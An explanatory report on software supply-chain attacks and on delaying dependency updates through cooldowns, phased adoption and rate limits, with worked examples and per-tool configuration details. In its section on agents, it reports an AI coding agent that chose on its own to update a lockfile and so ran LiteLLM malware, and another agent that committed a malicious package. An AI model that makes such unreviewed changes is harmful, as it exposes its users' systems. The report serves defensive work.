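# Rate limits, cooldowns and staged rollout for changes pushed to many repositories

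## How one change reaches many repositories, and what a delay can do

Rate limits, cooldowns and staged rollouts slow down a change that would otherwise enter thousands of software projects within hours. These projects share code, even if their owners have never heard of one another, and many use automatic tools that fetch new versions of that code soon after it appears. The tools are useful because old versions accumulate known security flaws and few people enjoy updating them by hand. But they also mean that a mistake or an attack in one popular component can spread as fast as an improvement. Waiting gives people time to catch bad changes, but it also delays good ones, a few of which are urgent. Whether the delay does more good than harm depends on how long it lasts and who imposes it.

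### Packages, releases and the tools that update them

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. The project's developers usually write only part of the code that the finished program runs. The rest comes from packages, which are ready-made components that other people maintain, such as one for sending web requests or one for formatting dates. A package that a project needs is called a dependency. It is a direct dependency if the developers asked for it by name, and a transitive one if it was included because another dependency needs it. A JavaScript application can have hundreds or thousands of transitive dependencies, most of which its developers never review, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

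Developers get packages from a registry, a public server from which a package manager (the program that installs packages) downloads releases. A release is one published version of a package. The npm registry serves JavaScript packages, and PyPI serves Python packages. Nesbitt notes in a survey of package managers that anyone in control of a package can publish a release with one command, and others can install it seconds later. Nobody has to approve it first. Debian, a Linux distribution with its own package archive, has long had a waiting period, but the registries for programming languages developed without one. An upload to Debian enters an area named unstable and moves to the next area, testing, after 2 to 10 days.

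Version numbers usually have three parts, as in 2.4.1. Under a convention called semantic versioning, the last number goes up for bug fixes, the middle one for new features that leave existing uses intact, and the first for changes that may break things. A developer can then ask for a range of versions instead of a single one, and the range can include releases that don't exist yet. In npm's notation, `^1.0.0` accepts any later release below 2.0.0, `~2.2.0` accepts only later bug fixes to 2.2, and a bare `3.2.2` accepts only that version. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which most dependency constraints accepted new compatible releases automatically.

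A lockfile limits this by recording the exact version of every package, direct and transitive, that an install produced. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the JavaScript lockfile is meant to ensure that teammates, deployments and automated tests all install exactly the same dependencies. As long as people install from the lockfile, a new release on the registry doesn't affect the project until something updates the lockfile.

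Many projects use an update bot, such as Dependabot or Renovate, which opens pull requests to move a repository to newer releases. A pull request is a proposed edit that other people can read and discuss before someone merges it into the project. Dependabot belongs to GitHub, which hosts repositories. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* distinguishes the bot's version updates, which keep packages current whether or not anything is wrong with them, from its security updates, which replace releases that have a known vulnerability. The bot looks for version updates on a schedule that the project chooses. Tanaka and colleagues report, citing a 2023 study by He and others, that 56.2% of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily.

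Continuous integration is the automatic building and testing of a project whenever someone makes or proposes a change. Automerge is a setting that merges a pull request without a human once its checks pass. With a bot, continuous integration and automerge, a release can get from the registry into a project without any action by its developers. The 2023 study found that third-party automerge tools merged only 8.17% of Dependabot pull requests, but some organisations turn automerge on by default across their projects. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* lists a "moderate" level of automerge as the default since 10 August 2026.

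The tests that run before an update is merged offer little protection against an attack. They check that the program still does what its developers expect, and a release that also copies passwords to a stranger can pass them all. Testing a release also means running it, so the damage can come before anyone merges the update. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes repositories that automatically took in a malicious version of trivy-action, a component for automated workflows, and ran it during their tests.

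### Two routes, and two kinds of bad change

A change can reach many repositories when projects pull the same release. The publisher uploads it once, and each project's bot or developers fetch it on their own schedule. The publisher has no list of recipients and cannot choose which projects get it first.

A change can also arrive because one sender pushes the same edit to many repositories. The sender may be a person, a script or an AI agent, and the edit need not involve a new release. Nesbitt mentions a recipe for OpenRewrite, a tool that edits code automatically, which adds a waiting period to Dependabot's configuration file. The software company Moderne documents another recipe that sets how often Dependabot checks for updates. A company could run either recipe over all its repositories in an afternoon, but any bug in the recipe would spread to them too. Unlike the publisher of a release,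 the sender knows every recipient, decides the order and can stop halfway. Cleaning up is harder, though, because there is no single copy on a registry to take down, so somebody has to reverse the edit in each repository that merged it.

On either route, the bad change may be malicious or merely faulty. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages. The altered versions rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in the browser. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says they were online for roughly two hours. Some maintainers have also shipped destructive updates to their own packages in protest, and Tanaka and colleagues list colors, faker and node-ipc among the examples.

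A faulty release does harm by accident. It may crash, remove a function that other programs rely on, or open a new security hole. Under semantic versioning, only releases that raise the first version number should contain breaking changes, but Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies of Maven, a package system for Java, that found them in smaller releases too.

Whether waiting helps depends on how quickly the problem shows. Malware that runs on installation tends to be noticed fast, and so does a bug that stops many programs from building. But Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular Java framework, was an accidental weakness in code that otherwise worked, and Datadog warns that vulnerabilities like it would get through any waiting period. GitHub concedes much the same about backdoors that an attacker plants and leaves dormant.

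### The race against withdrawal

A bad release harms a project only if the project adopts it before someone detects the problem and the registry withdraws the release. The time from publication to withdrawal is the removal time. Suppose that a project, left to its ordinary schedule, would take a new release *w* hours after publication, that some rule adds a delay of *d* hours, and that the removal time is *r* hours. The project adopts the bad release only if

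*w* + *d* < *r*.

If *d* is at least as long as *r*, no project adopts the release. If *d* is shorter, the delay protects only the projects whose adoption it pushes past *r*, and a project that would have checked early may still adopt the release later. The inequality treats *r* as fixed, which is disputable because some problems may come to light only when somebody installs the release, and if everybody waits, nobody installs it during the delay.

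Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, provides evidence of how large *r* is in practice. The paper reconstructs 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers published with stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days. These figures probably make waiting look more effective than it is, because the collection can include only attacks that somebody found.

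Withdrawing a bad release stops further adoption but doesn't remove the release from repositories that have already adopted it. When attackers compromised axios, a widely used JavaScript package, in March 2026, npm removed the bad version and pointed the "latest" label back to the previous one, according to Datadog. Cisco Talos, a security research group, still urged everyone who had downloaded the bad version to roll back and to search their systems for anything the malware had fetched.

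The same delay that can protect a project from a bad release prolongs its exposure when the release already in use has a security flaw and the new one fixes it. The project stays vulnerable until it adopts the fix, *w* + *d* hours after publication. There is no *r* to outlast. The flaw was there before the fix, and each hour of *d* gives attackers another hour to use it in every repository that the delay covers.

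The natural response is to delay ordinary releases but add a security bypass, a rule that lets a release skip the delay if it fixes a known vulnerability. Dependabot has such a rule, so its default three-day wait does not apply to security updates. But a bypass needs a reliable sign that the release really is a fix, and a registry's publication records don't always provide one. Santos-Grueiro describes the case of semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix for a very widely used npm package. A maintainer published it by hand, without the signed record of origin that earlier releases had carried. An optional policy in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, treats a missing record as a warning sign. It blocked the fix as a possible takeover, since a thief with a stolen password could also have published a release without the record.

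### Five places to put a delay

Five kinds of delay are in use or under discussion. They differ in who imposes them and where they hold up a change on its way from author to repository.

- A project's developers, or the makers of their tools by way of a default, impose a cooldown after publication: a minimum age that a release must reach before a tool will propose or install it (many tools call it minimum release age).
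- The operator of a registry imposes a registry hold before the release is available to anyone, between the maintainer's upload and the moment when the release becomes installable.
- The makers of a package manager or update bot impose phased adoption after publication, by giving each project its own pseudo-random date for taking the release, so that adoption spreads over a window.
- The operator of a hosting site or registry, or the owner of a bot, imposes a rate limit at the point of sending, merging or publishing, by capping how many pull requests, merges or publications may happen in a given time.
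- The sender of a campaign imposes a canary batch at the start of the campaign, by changing a small first group of repositories and then waiting for a soak time, during which problems may show, before starting the next batch.

### The example fleet

An invented example lets us compare these delays in common units. A fleet of 1,000 repositories all use one package, and an update bot checks each repository once a day. The checks are spread evenly across the 24 hours, so the bot checks about 42 repositories each hour, and each repository merges an update immediately. The example includes three releases: bad release A, which the registry withdraws after 3 hours; bad release B, which it withdraws after 60 hours; and an urgent security fix, which stays available.

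With no delay, 1,000 × *t*/24 repositories have adopted a release *t* hours after publication, up to the full 1,000 at 24 hours. Release A is available for 3 hours, so it reaches 125 repositories. Release B reaches all 1,000 within 24 hours, 36 hours before the registry withdraws it. Repositories adopt the fix at the same rate.

| Release | Withdrawn after | Result with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bad release A | 3 hours | 125 repositories adopt it |
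| Bad release B | 60 hours | All 1,000 repositories adopt it |
| Urgent fix | Never | The last repository has it after 24 hours; the average wait is 12 hours |

All of these numbers are illustrative assumptions, but some are close to the evidence. The two removal times follow Santos-Grueiro's figures, with A near the median of 3.1 hours and B at the known maximum of 2.5 days. The even spread of checks is based on how Dependabot schedules updates. It used to run them at 5 a.m. UTC unless a project set another time, which caused large spikes in usage. Since 2021 it has given each repository a random time instead (GitHub, *Dependabot now schedules version updates uniformly*, 2021).

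The fleet also simplifies scheduling and merging. According to GitHub's *Dependabot options reference*, a "daily" schedule in Dependabot means Monday to Friday, so no scheduled check would pick up a Saturday release until Monday. The fleet merges updates at once, but Renovate's documentation advises allowing about two hours for an automerge, and most projects leave the decision to a person, who may take days or never make it. These simplifications make the fleet faster than most real collections of repositories, so it probably overstates how many would adopt release A through a bot. It leaves out other routes to adoption, such as a developer installing the newest version by hand.

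In the example, the urgent fix also arrives with the next daily check, like any other release. A working security bypass could exempt it from any added delay. Dependabot now waits three days by default before it proposes a version update, so the no-delay figures describe a fleet whose owners have turned that default off.

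## How fast a bad release spreads when nothing slows it

In the example fleet, bad release A stays online for three hours and gets into an eighth of the repositories. The malicious versions in the axios attack were online for about as long. Someone who had taken over a maintainer's npm account published them on 31 March 2026, and npm removed them within three hours, according to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's threat researchers' review of recent attacks. The security company GitGuardian then searched public repositories for projects that had moved to a bad version. Its count is an unusually detailed record of how quickly ordinary projects adopt a new release.

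### From upload to merge in under an hour

According to GitGuardian, the bad version was uploaded at 00:20, and the first commit (a saved change) that moved a public repository to it came five minutes later. The registry's timestamp for the upload, which Datadog Security Labs reproduce, is 00:21:58 UTC, so the gap may have been closer to three minutes. Dependabot made that first commit. It normally writes its edits to a separate branch, a parallel line of work on the same files, and opens a pull request from there. The commit therefore shows how soon the bot offered the release, but the project may never have accepted it.

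At least 895 public repositories moved to a malicious version while it was online. Only 527 of them were still available when GitGuardian analysed how the change had got in.

| How the bad axios version arrived | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Direct push to a branch | 313 |
| Pull request | 214 |
| Pull requests that a bot opened | 154 (111 Dependabot, 30 Renovate, 13 other bots) |
| Pull requests merged into the main branch | 95 |
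| Merges that a bot carried out | 50 |

GitGuardian describes the 95 merges as 60%, without saying of what. They are 62% of the 154 pull requests that bots opened and 44% of all 214, so the percentage almost certainly refers to the bots' pull requests. On that reading, bots both opened and merged about a third of them with no human involved. That share isn't comparable with the 8.17% in the 2023 study, partly because a three-hour window favours projects that merge automatically over those that wait for a person.

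People merged the other 45. Human approval evidently doesn't help much if reviewers treat the bot's pull requests as routine, as GitGuardian thinks many do. The largest group, the 313 direct pushes, involved no pull request. GitGuardian doesn't break these down further, but a developer who runs an update command and commits the result would produce such a push. A delay that exists only in the update bot wouldn't affect it.

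Dependabot proposed the bad release to generator-jhipster, a tool for creating the starting code of web applications, 40 minutes after publication, and the project merged it at 56 minutes. The project's workflow switched on automerge for every Dependabot pull request except those that raised the first part of the version number. That exception is a sensible precaution against breaking changes, but it relies on publishers to number their releases honestly. The attacker had numbered this one 1.14.1, which looks like a small bug fix. GitGuardian ran a simple search of GitHub and found thousands of workflows that automerge Dependabot's pull requests.

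In the earlier inequality, *w* was 56 minutes for this project and *r* was at most three hours. An extra delay of just over two hours would have kept the release out.

The full size of the outbreak is harder to establish. GitGuardian could search only public repositories, and many companies keep their code in private ones. It also couldn't detect installations that left no change in a repository, such as when a developer installs a package without committing anything, or a build machine without a lockfile fetches the newest version the project's range allows. The 368 repositories that were gone by the time of the analysis may have differed from the rest, since an owner who discovers malware has a reason to take a repository offline. Even where a repository recorded the change, the malware may not have run there or been shipped to users.

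Download figures suggest how much a count of repositories could miss. Vanderlee and Carrera give axios over 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million in an average three hours. Most were presumably of older versions that lockfiles had pinned. But if even 1% were of a bad version, that would be about 18,000 downloads, twenty times the number of repositories that GitGuardian found. Google's responders helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on axios, and the malicious update reportedly reached several of them, so some projects may have received it without depending on axios directly.

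### Harm before anyone merges

Of the bots' 154 pull requests, 59 were not merged. Those projects may still have been exposed, because continuous integration could have run the new code on a build machine as soon as the pull request opened.

Installation alone was enough to run the axios malware. According to StepSecurity, which makes a monitoring tool for automated builds, the malware contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command, before npm had finished working out which other packages to install. A reviewer who rejected the pull request ten minutes later would have protected the main branch, but the malware could already have accessed anything the build machine could reach.

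How much the malware could reach depends on the project's settings. According to GitGuardian, GitHub's ordinary setting for testing pull requests gives the code read-only access to the repository and withholds the project's stored passwords and keys. Malware can still copy the source code, which matters if the repository is private. A more privileged setting exposes every secret in the project's build configuration, and GitGuardian regards a project that uses it as fully compromised once the malicious code runs.

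Malware of this kind can therefore do harm as soon as a bot opens the pull request. Making the bot wait before it proposes a release can prevent that harm, but delaying only the merge may be too late.

### Moved references and an agent's update

Twelve days before the axios attack, some projects ran malicious code without changing the version number they used. The code was in trivy-action, Aqua Security's component for vulnerability checks. A project can refer to such a component by a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code, or by a version tag, which can be moved to a different state. Attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code, according to the security consultancy 1898 & Co. A workflow that referred to one of those tags would fetch the malicious code on its next run, even if no person or bot had edited the project.

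Pinning a component to a commit hash is the recommended precaution, and it should protect a project from a moved tag because the hash stays the same. But GitGuardian found a few cases in which the project's update bot, Renovate, replaced the pinned hash with a malicious one while the version tag stayed the same. In most of these cases, the edit to the workflow file also triggered the workflow, so the malicious code ran immediately. GitGuardian suggests a Renovate rule that updates the hash only when the version changes too, which it says would have prevented some of the compromises.

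According to the news aggregator daily.dev, another GitGuardian analysis found that 474 of 30,353 sampled repositories (1.6%) ran the malicious trivy-action on 19 and 20 March. They included repositories belonging to Canonical, Microsoft and NASA. Because GitGuardian counted repositories that ran the code, this figure comes closer to measuring harm than the axios count does. The percentage can't be applied to other attacks without knowing how GitGuardian chose the sample.

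AI coding agents can also bring in a bad release, and they don't follow an update bot's schedule. When LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models, was compromised, 1,705 other packages on PyPI could have pulled in the malicious version, according to daily.dev's summary. In one case that GitGuardian helped investigate, an agent working on a machine-learning experiment that used LiteLLM decided to update the project's lockfile, which downloaded and ran the malware. The company's security monitoring didn't cover the experiment, and the infection was noticed only because the system was under unusual load.

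Vanderlee and Carrera mention a different failure, in which an agent co-wrote a commit that added a malicious package to a legitimate cryptocurrency trading project. The project had no earlier, safe version of the package to stay on. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents do this, but they show that a company could slow down every update bot it runs and still adopt a release within minutes of publication.

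### When each victim publishes the next bad release

Withdrawing the bad axios versions stopped their spread, but withdrawal isn't enough to stop a worm, which is malware that spreads itself from one victim to the next. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* describes one on npm called Shai-Hulud. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched their machine for credentials. If it found any that allowed publishing the victim's packages, it used them to publish infected releases, and anyone who installed one could become the next victim. The time to removal started again with each new release.

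Suppose that all 1,000 repositories in the example fleet also use a second package, and that its maintainer's repository is one of them. That repository takes bad release A two hours after publication, and the worm immediately publishes a bad release of the second package. The registry withdraws this release after three hours as well, so it is online from hour 2 to hour 5. Together, the two releases reach every repository whose daily check falls in the first five hours. That is about 208 repositories, compared with the 125 that release A would reach alone.

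If the same thing keeps happening at two-hour intervals, *n* further releases reach

1,000 × (3 + 2*n*)/24

repositories, up to the full 1,000. Eleven further releases are enough to reach the whole fleet in a day, although none of them is online for more than three hours. A delay of over three hours throughout the fleet would stop the chain at the start, because the maintainer's repository would never take release A. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, since a registry that has identified the malware can remove later copies faster or refuse them.

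npm did refuse them in September 2025. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud on 14 September, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that carried known traces of the malware. The security company Socket made the attack public on 15 September, and the number of affected packages was over 500 and still growing when the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) came out two weeks later. The US government's cybersecurity agency gave the same figure in CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert of 23 September.

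Researchers identified a second worm on 24 November. It had compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total, according to an unofficial count by a security vendor (Datadog Security Labs, *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm*, 2025). The first wave, two months earlier, may have left attackers with credentials they could still use. GitHub warns that attackers can keep stolen credentials and use them in a new attack weeks or months later. The trivy-action compromise began in a similar way, after Aqua Security failed to replace all the credentials exposed in an earlier attack.

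More precise timings are available for the worms of 2026. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack shows how fragile modern JavaScript supply chains can* cites these figures from TanStack's post-mortem. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* links the attack to the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, active since 29 April.

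The same campaign reached AntV, a family of charting packages, later in May. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reports 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, all connected to one maintainer's account. The same article also gives a slightly lower count of 637 versions of 317 packages, all published within 22 minutes.

These bursts don't measure how fast a worm travels between victims, because one account with rights to hundreds of packages can alter them all without infecting anyone new. The number of victims is less certain. The AntV malware used stolen logins to create more than 2,500 GitHub repositories. StepSecurity treats the number of such repositories as a minimum for the number of infected environments, but that seems too confident because one stolen login could have created several.

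The ChainDrop worm gives better evidence of spread from one publisher to another. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) traces it from a single release of the keyv package to 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours, or more than nine versions a minute. At the time of that count, on 4 August, at least 14 organisations had been affected and the number of packages was still rising. Microsoft also found over 400 affected packages, belonging to multiple unrelated publishers.

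The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), published two days later, gives a lower figure of over 1,300 versions and puts the affected packages' combined downloads at two billion a month. The advisory doesn't explain the large difference in versions, but the package counts roughly agree. If a registry had taken three hours to remove the first keyv release, hundreds of others would already have been published.

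Other outbreaks in 2026 stayed small. A worm in February used 19 packages whose names imitated those of popular tools, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). An update bot would have had no reason to add those to an existing project, since they weren't new releases of anything it used. In September the AntV malware reappeared unchanged in four packages, as described in ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

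On 8 October researchers caught a malicious release of a development kit from the company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). If the registry had withdrawn the release then, it would have reached about eight repositories in the example fleet. Like the earlier worms, the malware could republish itself, so early detection also left it less time to reach another publisher.

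### A faulty release with no attacker

An honest mistake can spread by the same route. The npm package is-promise contains a tiny function that checks whether a value is a promise, JavaScript's placeholder for a result that hasn't arrived yet. On 25 April 2020 its maintainer published version 2.2.0, which added support for a newer way of loading JavaScript code. The release was numbered as a compatible update, so version ranges accepted it automatically. But it had packaging errors, and programs began to crash when they tried to load it, including Facebook's Create React App, which developers use to start new web projects, and Google's command-line tools for its Firebase service. The maintainer published a working version, 2.2.2, within hours.

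Crashes on that scale are hard to overlook, so the repair came quickly. But publishing a repair doesn't install it. Suppose a similar release enters the example fleet and its maintainer replaces it with a working one after three hours. By then 125 repositories have the faulty release, and unless somebody intervenes by hand, each stays broken until its next update check, 24 hours after it took the release. Because the repair isn't tied to a vulnerability, a security bypass wouldn't apply, and these repositories would also have to wait out any added delay before getting it.

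## How cooldowns work in update bots and package managers

A cooldown holds back a new release until a set time after its publication. It doesn't inspect the code or the publisher, so it can protect a project even from malware that no scanner recognises yet, provided that somebody detects the malware before the cooldown ends.

### From a list of releases to one choice

Update bots and package managers apply a cooldown in much the same way. If *d* is the cooldown and *t* is the current time, the tool goes through these steps for each package:

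1. List the releases that the project could use. Any release that the registry has withdrawn is no longer on the list.
2. Read the publication time *p* of each release.
3. Discard every release for which *t* − *p* < *d*.
4. Choose the newest release that remains.
5. If no newer release remains, keep the current version. A package manager with no current version to keep must either stop with an error or install a release that is too young.

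Suppose a repository uses version 2.4.0 of a package, and its update bot checks for new versions at 09:00 every day and applies a three-day cooldown. The maintainer publishes 2.4.1 on 1 June at 10:00. An attacker publishes a malicious 2.5.0 on 2 June at 15:00, and the registry withdraws it three hours later. The maintainer publishes a clean 2.5.1 on 3 June at 08:00.

| Time of check | Cutoff for publication | New releases old enough | Result |
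|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, 09:00 | 1 June, 09:00 | None | Stays on 2.4.0 |
| 5 June, 09:00 | 2 June, 09:00 | 2.4.1 | Moves to 2.4.1 |
| 6 June, 09:00 | 3 June, 09:00 | 2.4.1 and 2.5.1 | Moves to 2.5.1 |

At the 4 June check, version 2.4.1 is an hour short of the three-day cooldown, so the bot doesn't propose it until the next day's check. The total delay is the cooldown plus the time until the next check. The bot never proposes 2.5.0, because the registry withdrew it long before its cooldown ended. Without the cooldown, a repository whose daily check ran at 16:00 on 2 June would have updated to 2.5.0.

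The waiting period applies to each version separately. According to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*, the bot does not wait for a package to go some time without a release. With a three-day wait, a package released daily will therefore still produce daily updates, each three days old. A wait of the same length for every release should mostly delay pull requests, not make them much rarer, although GitHub presented less noise from frequent updates as a benefit when it launched Dependabot's cooldown.

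In the example fleet, a three-day cooldown keeps bad releases A and B out of all 1,000 repositories, because no repository can take a release before hour 72. A one-day cooldown still stops A, but all 1,000 repositories adopt B between hours 24 and 48, before its withdrawal at hour 60. Even so, a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed.

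### Delaying the proposal or the installation

An update bot applies the cooldown before it proposes a release, but some ways of holding a release back are safer than others. Renovate can create a branch containing the new release and attach a status check that changes from "pending" to "passing" once the release is old enough. It can also wait until then to create the branch. Waiting is now the default, and Renovate recommends it when a minimum age is set.

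The pending check can block a merge, but a project's tests may run the new code as soon as the branch exists. When Renovate holds back the branch, the tests have nothing to run on. The update appears on the bot's dashboard, where a developer can still force it through before the cooldown ends.

A package manager's cooldown limits which releases the program can choose when it resolves dependencies. The cooldown applies whether a bot, a developer or a coding agent runs the command, so it might have prevented many of the direct pushes in the axios attack, as well as the agent's download of the malicious LiteLLM release.

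Renovate advises setting a minimum release age in both the bot and the package manager. The bot checks the age of the release it is proposing, then calls the package manager to rewrite the lockfile. The package manager may add transitive dependencies whose age the bot has not checked. A direct dependency released three weeks ago could therefore bring in a malicious transitive dependency published ten minutes ago, if the version range allows that release. Renovate cannot read the minimum age from the package manager's configuration, so the two must be set separately.

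For npm, Renovate closes most of this gap. It passes npm a cutoff date, which is the current time minus the cooldown, and npm ignores any release after that date. But npm stops with an error if the lockfile already contains a release newer than the cutoff. In that case, Renovate tries again without the cutoff and logs a warning. A project that has just adopted a cooldown may therefore lack protection for its transitive dependencies until Renovate next rebuilds the whole lockfile.

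A bot's cooldown can also conflict with the package manager's. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes projects where Dependabot wrote a lockfile containing a release that pnpm 11 then rejected as too new. The automated builds failed because they used a "frozen" installation, which checks the versions in a lockfile but cannot change them. Making the bot's cooldown longer than the package manager's should prevent this for packages the bot updates directly, but transitive dependencies in the new lockfile may still be too new.

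### Defaults, units and exemptions

Dependabot and pnpm now impose a delay unless a user turns it off, but most package managers leave the choice to the user.

| Tool | Current default | Unit | Covers transitive dependencies? | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days | Days | Not reliably | Exclusion list; security updates |
| Renovate | Off; 3 days in the npm, PyPI and Rust presets | Written out, such as "3 days" | Leaves them to the package manager | Package rules; security updates |
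| pnpm | 1 day, loose | Minutes | Yes | Package names, patterns or exact versions |
| npm | Off | Days | Yes | Exclusion list |
| uv | Off | Date or duration | Yes | Override for each package |
| pip | Off | Date or number of days | Yes | Change the option for one run |
| Bundler | Off | Days | Yes | Separate setting for each package source |
| Cargo | Off; experimental | Duration, such as "14 days" | Yes | Request an exact version |

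Cooldowns are easy to misconfigure because package managers use different units. mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* lists days for npm but minutes for pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager. A developer who copies the number 7 from an npm configuration into pnpm's will get a cooldown of seven minutes instead of seven days.

Dependabot's cooldown became configurable in July 2025. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) recommended a cooldown for stable projects, packages with frequent releases and teams that wanted fewer small updates. The announcement did not mention malicious releases. Projects could set a general delay and separate delays for changes to the first, middle and last parts of the version number. At launch, the feature covered every package ecosystem Dependabot supported except NuGet, the package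 system for Microsoft's .NET.

On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot version updates, citing supply chain attacks as the reason. The default covers all supported ecosystems on github.com, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*. Self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server gets it in version 3.23. A project can set a different delay or opt out.

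Renovate's option, a waiting period introduced in 2019, is older and was originally meant to protect projects from withdrawn releases, according to Tanaka and colleagues. npm lets maintainers withdraw a release within 72 hours of publication, which could break the build of a project that had already adopted it.

Renovate's *Security Presets* includes ready-made configurations with a three-day wait for npm, Python and Rust packages. The stated reasons for the npm wait are the risk that a package is withdrawn and the time needed to detect malware. The Rust preset's description likewise cites the 72-hour period in which owners can delete a new package, while the Python preset's cites only malware. Since version 42, Renovate's "best practices" configuration has included the npm preset, so projects that use that configuration get the npm wait automatically.

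pnpm introduced its cooldown in September 2025 and has applied one day by default since version 11. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says that a 24-hour delay will most likely keep a bad version out, because detection is usually quick. But the default is loose, which means that pnpm will install a release that is too young if no older one satisfies the request. For an established package with a wide version range, there is usually an older release to choose. If somebody asks for an exact version that came out an hour ago, pnpm's default won't stop the installation.

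Setting the minimum age explicitly makes pnpm strict, so it stops with an error when no release is old enough. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, this happens even if the user sets the default of 1,440 minutes. Teams can therefore enforce the one-day wait by writing it into their configuration. A separate option can also switch between loose and strict behaviour.

A lockfile can bypass a cooldown if it was created under weaker rules. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm has rechecked the releases in the lockfile and stopped the installation if one fails, as Santos-Grueiro describes. The `trustLockfile` option turns these checks off. pnpm advises against using it where outside contributors can edit the lockfile, because they could add a release that the project's rules would have rejected.

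npm added a cooldown in version 11.10.0 in February 2026. The first version had no exclusion list, as Socket (2026) reported, which was a problem for companies that wanted to delay other people's packages but not their own. npm added an exclusion list in version 11.17.0. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* describes a similar problem for companies that store private packages on its Artifactory server. Recent versions of pnpm and Yarn wait a day by default, so a company's own new release may also be unavailable to its developers for a day after they upload it.

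Exempting the company's packages solves that, but it also exempts any malicious release under the same names. If a worm like Shai-Hulud infected one of the exempt packages, the company's other projects could adopt the infected release at once. pnpm also allows exemptions for exact versions, which are safer but take more work to maintain. According to Kochan's *pnpm 11.0*, pnpm's command for repairing known vulnerabilities adds the minimum patched version to the exclusion list, so developers don't have to add each fix by hand.

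The Python tools uv and pip accept either a fixed date or a relative duration as the cutoff for new releases. A fixed date is useful for reproducing an old installation, because the tool ignores everything published after it. It works badly as a cooldown, because with a cutoff of 1 June, a release from 2 June is still unavailable in December. A duration such as seven days moves the cutoff forward as time passes. uv has supported durations since December 2025, and pip since version 26.1. Pareto Security notes that pip accepts them only as a number of days in the form `P7D`.

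Bundler, the package manager for Ruby projects, added a cooldown in version 4.0.13 in June 2026. A project can apply the cooldown to the public registry but not to its private package server, so it doesn't need a list of internal package names. A developer can set the cooldown to zero for a single command. Releases already in the lockfile are exempt, so turning the feature on doesn't break an existing project.

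Cargo, Rust's package manager, has had a cooldown in its experimental builds since August 2026. Rust's *cargo_min_publish_age* specifies that Cargo will not use a release that is too new unless it is already in the lockfile, and will report an error if no compatible release is left. A developer who needs a new release early can request its exact version, which Cargo then records in the lockfile, so the configuration doesn't need a permanent exemption.

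The same proposal includes an example automated build that allows releases of any age, updates the project's packages and runs its tests. Such a build could reveal compatibility problems early. But it would also run the newest releases on a build machine, so anyone who copies the example should keep passwords and publishing credentials off that machine.

### How a young release still gets in

A bot's cooldown has no effect on a developer who runs an update command by hand. Suppose the example fleet's bot has a three-day cooldown and its package manager has none. In 100 of the repositories, a developer also updates the packages once a day, at times spread evenly across the 24 hours. About 13 of these repositories adopt bad release A (100 × 3/24 = 12.5), and all 100 adopt B. The bot's cooldown still protects the other 900.

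A cooldown in the package manager would also protect the 100 repositories, but not every package manager has one. Developers are still discussing the feature for Go, PHP's Composer and Dart's pub. Projects in these languages can delay updates through a bot, but anyone who installs a package directly may still get a release that is minutes old.

Each cooldown also covers only the package manager that it belongs to. If a developer uses pnpm for a project, npm for a command-line tool and pip for a short script on the same machine, pnpm's cooldown doesn't affect npm or pip. Pareto Security gives separate settings for pip, Poetry, PDM and conda, which can all install Python packages. conda's default solver, the component that chooses versions, doesn't support the cooldown, so users have to switch to the classic solver first.

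The bot itself can let in a young release during lockfile maintenance, when it has the package manager rebuild the lockfile from scratch. This may move many transitive dependencies to newer releases, and Renovate cannot check their ages because the package manager chooses them. For npm, the cutoff date that Renovate passes should filter out young releases. If a package manager receives no such date, its own cooldown is the only protection. When a project uses the three-day presets, Renovate adds a warning to lockfile maintenance pull requests. The presets also exempt several other kinds of update from the wait, including replacing one package with another and rolling back to an earlier release.

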